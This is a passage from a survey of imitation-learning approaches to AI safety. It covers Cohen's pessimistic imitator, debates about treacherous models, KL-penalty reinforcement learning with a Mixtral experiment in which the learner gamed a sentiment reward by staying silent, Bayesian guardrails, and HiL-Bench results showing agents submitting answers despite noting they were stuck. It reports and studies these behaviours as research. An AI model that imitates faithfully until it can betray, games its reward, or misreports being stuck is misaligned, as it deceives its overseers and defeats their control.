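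At first, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/ε) queries, about ε of the weight remains. From then on, each query eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the total is roughly 1,000 queries, compared with the million required in Christiano's example.

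Christiano accepted that this settled the question for demonstrators who never act at random, and expected the number of queries for other demonstrators to grow with the square of ε/δ. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At one query per second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 4 × 10²² years. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, the ratio reaches 2¹⁰⁰ if treacherous models can be 100 bits shorter than the honest one. Christiano would not be surprised by that difference in models a trillion bits long.

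Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to betray, so removing the second part should leave something simpler. Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long description of a human and then run it. Cohen also argued that a single treacherous model leads to only one query, however much more weight it has than the true model. But according to Christiano, a treacherous model that is 100 bits shorter than the honest one implies around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models, because there are that many ways to pad it with useless bits.

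Neither Cohen nor Christiano proved which kind of model is shorter, and the travel agency example can't settle the question because it contains no treacherous models. If Cohen is right about their length, the proved bounds greatly overestimate how often the imitator needs to ask for help, but if Christiano is right, an imitator with a safe α might hardly ever act alone.

### Does the setup assume the problem away?

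Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", made a different objection. Inner alignment means ensuring that a model selected for performing well in training does not secretly pursue some other goal. Hubinger wrote that Cohen had assumed this entire problem away by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian, when in practice developers train a neural network and can't be sure what kind of model they get.

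Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models. Some of these models could have goals, such as one that simulates an alien civilisation and predicts well only until it can do damage. Shah thought the imitator did address inner alignment because it protects against selecting such a model, though it mostly didn't address the parts that make the problem hard in practice. Kosoy called the objection completely unfair, because inner alignment is a problem even for perfect Bayesians.

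Hubinger then withdrew the comment, saying he had misread the setup and was now much more excited about the research. He still thought most of the danger lay in the differences between neural network training and Bayesian updating. Training usually finds a single model that is easy to reach, rather than a ranked list of models that includes the true one. Several networks trained the same way may also make the same mistakes, and then they would not disagree when the imitator needs them to. Cohen agreed this could happen and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. He also accepted Kosoy's point that the design does not protect against a malign model that attacks through the physical side effects of running it rather than through its predictions.

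Cohen later argued with Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, November 2025), that treacherous imitators are unlikely even without this kind of protection. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. This is less reassuring if the imitator gets opportunities that no human has had, because nobody has data on what people would do with them. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six specific arguments. In one, by Christiano, a predictor comes to believe that its data are a broadcast by intelligent beings, who have picked an important and exploitable world to copy and will later slip in harmful errors. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from such a world. In another, by Hubinger and colleagues, a network contains an agent that imitates well during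 training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such an agent only approves the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating, so training should replace it with something that always approves. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's architecture.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

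Even a perfect imitator can do little that its demonstrator couldn't, except work faster or at lower cost. Adam Shimi, another commenter on Cohen's post, argued that if any other kind of AI can become superhuman, developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. Cohen agreed completely. Developers of language models get around this limit by training an imitator further with reinforcement learning, while penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found problems with that approach in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025).

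Another answer is to combine many imitators. A person tackles a hard problem by giving parts of it to imitators of that person. A new imitator then learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of it help the person with still harder problems. Christiano, who was interested in the imitator for this purpose, thought such a scheme might be possible in principle but would probably not produce an aligned system. Small errors also add up. If each of N imitators makes a disaster (1 + ε) times as likely, where ε is now this small excess risk, the team could make it (1 + ε)ᴺ times as likely, so ε can be no larger than about 1/N. Christiano suspected that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, which for a team of a million imitators means roughly a million queries or more. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better. He thought his approach could achieve a guarantee of the (1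 + ε) kind, but he hadn't proved it.

Shimi worried that each round of imitation would drift further from the original person. Cohen expected that his bounds could be chained across rounds but would grow. Kosoy did not consider this fatal, because adding rounds is like imitating for longer, and designers could compensate with a smaller α. She was more concerned about realizability, because after enough rounds the team becomes too complex for any imitator to model exactly.

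## What changes with finite time and neural networks

The idealised agents compare many models, but ordinary training usually finds only one, as Hubinger pointed out. An imitator with a single model would never ask for help, because only disagreement between models prompts a query.

### Replacing every hypothesis with a few networks

The obvious substitute is an ensemble, in which developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. If five networks trained on recordings of careful pump operators give different predictions about an overheated pump, the agent asks for help. But it won't ask if all five make the same mistake, as Hubinger feared.

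The theorems assume realizability, which rules out a mistake shared by all the models, but nothing guarantees that this assumption holds for an ensemble of five networks. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. When a catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data.

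Running many models is also expensive. In the comments on Cohen's 2021 post, Paul Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time. He estimated that Vanessa Kosoy's query rule would multiply the computation for each decision by ε/δ, the ratio that also limits the number of queries. If that ratio is 1,000, a developer pays to run a thousand models for a decision that a rival makes with one, and the rival could spend the same money on a much larger network.

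Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms can probably consider several hypotheses without running each in full, since a treacherous model is itself an efficient program that has to keep track of both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano answered that such a model only has to consider a few hypotheses, whereas the agent needs a set broad enough to include every threat. Kosoy also suggested testing for disagreement without a large ensemble, by training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily each network learns.

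Cohen's thesis more directly reduces the computation needed to measure uncertainty. It presents a faster kind of Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The standard method takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of data points, while Cohen's takes time proportional to n log n. For a million data points, this reduces the number of steps from about 10¹⁸ to about 20 million. Cohen's method beat other fast ones at predicting numerical quantities, which is much easier than predicting what a person will do next.

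### The KL penalty

When developers of language models train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, they usually keep it close to its original behaviour with a KL penalty. This training cost grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a trusted base policy. If π is the new policy and β is the base policy, the KL divergence for one action is

KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a))

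If the base policy takes an action one time in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes an action that the new policy sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, so a limit on the divergence rules that action out. Some other measures lack this property, including total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy is perfectly safe.

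The KL penalty fails in a different way, because the base policy only imitates the people developers trust. Suppose those people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 1%. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that also presses the button 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the imitator, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. A policy that presses the button every time has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator.

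### Why a careful imitator leaves an opening

A good Bayesian imitator must give such actions some probability. In a new situation it lacks the data to rule them out, and it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, because its prior favours short programs. Maximising reward is simple in this sense, because a program that searches for the plan with the most reward can be short even if the plan is elaborate.

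Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem using the device from Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11, a copy that behaves identically to the original until an unprecedented event E. Here they copy a model of the trusted people and add a few lines of program that switch it to a policy with nearly maximal reward once E has happened. If those lines take up Δ bits, the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. As in Theorem 11, data from before E can't change that ratio.

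After E, therefore, the imitator gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least about 2^−Δ, and a reinforcement learner can adopt that policy while diverging from the imitator by roughly Δ bits (a nat is 1.44 bits). This divergence occurs only once, because the learner's behaviour then fits the altered models and the imitator predicts more of the same. The copy of the world made the agent more cautious in the 2020 design, but here the copy of the people lets the learner act recklessly with little divergence from the imitator.

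Δ is the length needed to describe the reward function, the event E and a number that sets the target value, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how safe the people are or how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that E has to be more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the natural logarithm of the natural logarithm of time, which is only about 3.3 after a trillion steps.

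The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a modest KL budget, but not that training will find it. That policy is dangerous only if getting nearly maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward, and the agent is clever enough to notice this. The theorem also assumes an imitator that considers every computable model, which no real network does.

### A teacher who says nothing

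Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The reinforcement learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Unmodified Mixtral also served as the base policy. A smaller model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the score was the learner's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

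Developers normally apply a fixed penalty per token. In this task, the agent either ignored that penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or, when the penalty was higher, learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the network so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which was scored as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few replies. After that, silence used almost none of it, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a silent teacher staying silent. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget on the same strategy but had only moderate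 success.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations developers collect for training. If they are right, the learned policy was further from human behaviour than from the base policy, which models that behaviour. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

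Longer conversations with the same total budget had about the same share of empty replies at 10 nats and a larger share at 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. A developer who watches only that average could therefore miss the change in replies.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had earned too little reward. It shows that a reinforcement learner can push an imitator into simple behaviour that would be rare in people. The resulting teacher was rude but not dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general.

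### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy instead. As long as the true model is among its serious models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the button example, the true model gives zero probability to pressing the button, so the imitator does too, and no finite budget allows the agent to press it.

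They summarize the change as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Cohen and Hutter had already used the first phrase as the name of Corollary 12 in their 2020 paper. That corollary is a separate result about the reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case. It involves no KL penalty and still holds.

Under the new proposal, the agent has to decline to act when the serious models disagree completely, because every action then has a probability of zero and no policy fits the budget. Ideally, it then asks a human. Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently enough for practical use. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any penalty for inhuman behaviour may hold back a superhuman agent, and they hope for "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

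The imitator's rule for choosing serious models can also be used to check another agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any serious theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. The probability that the guardrail ever underestimates the true risk is at most α divided by the true theory's prior weight, the same bound as on the probability of failure in the imitator's Theorem 2. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate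 values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's example could reduce it.

### Bounds for agents with limited time

Other researchers have replaced guarantees about infinite time with finite bounds by assuming more about the world or the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. It also assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action.

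The agent samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but hands over to the mentor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the planned action. In the pump example, the trap model implies that the mentor never pulls the right lever. The agent therefore waits for the mentor to pull it, because that would prove the lever safe. Under Kosoy's assumption, the mentor must sometimes pull the right lever if it is better, so a long run of left pulls is evidence that it is not better.

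This assumption allows a stronger kind of competitiveness than matching the mentor, because Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. If H = 1/(1 − γ) is the agent's effective planning horizon, total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of queries at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Leaving out constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps limits regret to 1,000 and queries to ten. But the constants are large, and the regret bound includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor alone makes the bound meaningless unless the horizon exceeds about 10¹⁸ steps. The designers must also set the agent's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

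Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference in their 2024 paper because computing a posterior is too hard in complex environments. Their agent instead relies on the similarity between inputs. It sees an input described by n numbers, then either acts or asks a mentor for help. They assume that reusing the mentor's answer from another input raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

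An example based on their impossibility proof shows that similarity alone is not enough. Suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action, and L is 1. A wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks only 100 times has to guess in nearly every section. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

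This is why Plaut and colleagues also need the mentor's policy to come from a learnable class, one that can't fit arbitrary patterns of answers. Their agent gives less weight to policies that mispredict the mentor. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor chose that action. Over T rounds, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 times, ignoring constants and logarithms.

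Plaut and colleagues extend this to reward in their 2025 paper. They start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each act separately, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to a mentor that avoided it. The regret in reward is at most about T times the regret in avoiding catastrophe. After they adjust the settings, both regret and queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means for queries, leaving out constants.

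| Numbers describing each state (n) | Queries in a million steps | Steps before queries fall to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

The bound gets worse because the agent has to ask about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. These are worst-case figures, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them considerably. But they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

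### When current agents ask

Language-model agents can already ask humans for help, but no theorem covers when they do so. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. An agent could question a simulated human, which supplied a missing fact only if asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of missing facts it obtained by asking.

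| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL gaps resolved | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

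Success rates fell so much partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. If it resolves each of four gaps with 61% probability, it resolves all four only 14% of the time. The agents also asked many useless questions. Only 26% to 57% of their questions were about a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task.

The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, whereas Claude often noticed. In 45% of one class of its failures on SQL tasks, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Cohen's imitator can't fail this way, because disagreement between its models automatically creates a probability of asking for help.

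Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The models in the table date from early 2026 and stronger ones have since appeared, so the exact figures are out of date. The benchmark tests only whether agents notice missing facts, and a model could learn to do that without learning to notice danger.

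The theorems count an agent's queries but assume that the mentor is always available to answer immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes what happens when one person runs several coding agents at once and two of them stop with questions. An agent can sometimes find the answer in old records or test files instead of asking, which leaves the person free to help the others.

By the end of 2026, some developers were running dozens of agents on one project for days or weeks. Suppose 50 agents each take one action a minute and ask for help on 1.5% of steps, as the imitator did in the travel agency simulation. They would ask 45 questions an hour. If each answer took two minutes, one person would need 90 minutes to answer an hour's questions, and the queue would grow unless the agents learned to ask less often.
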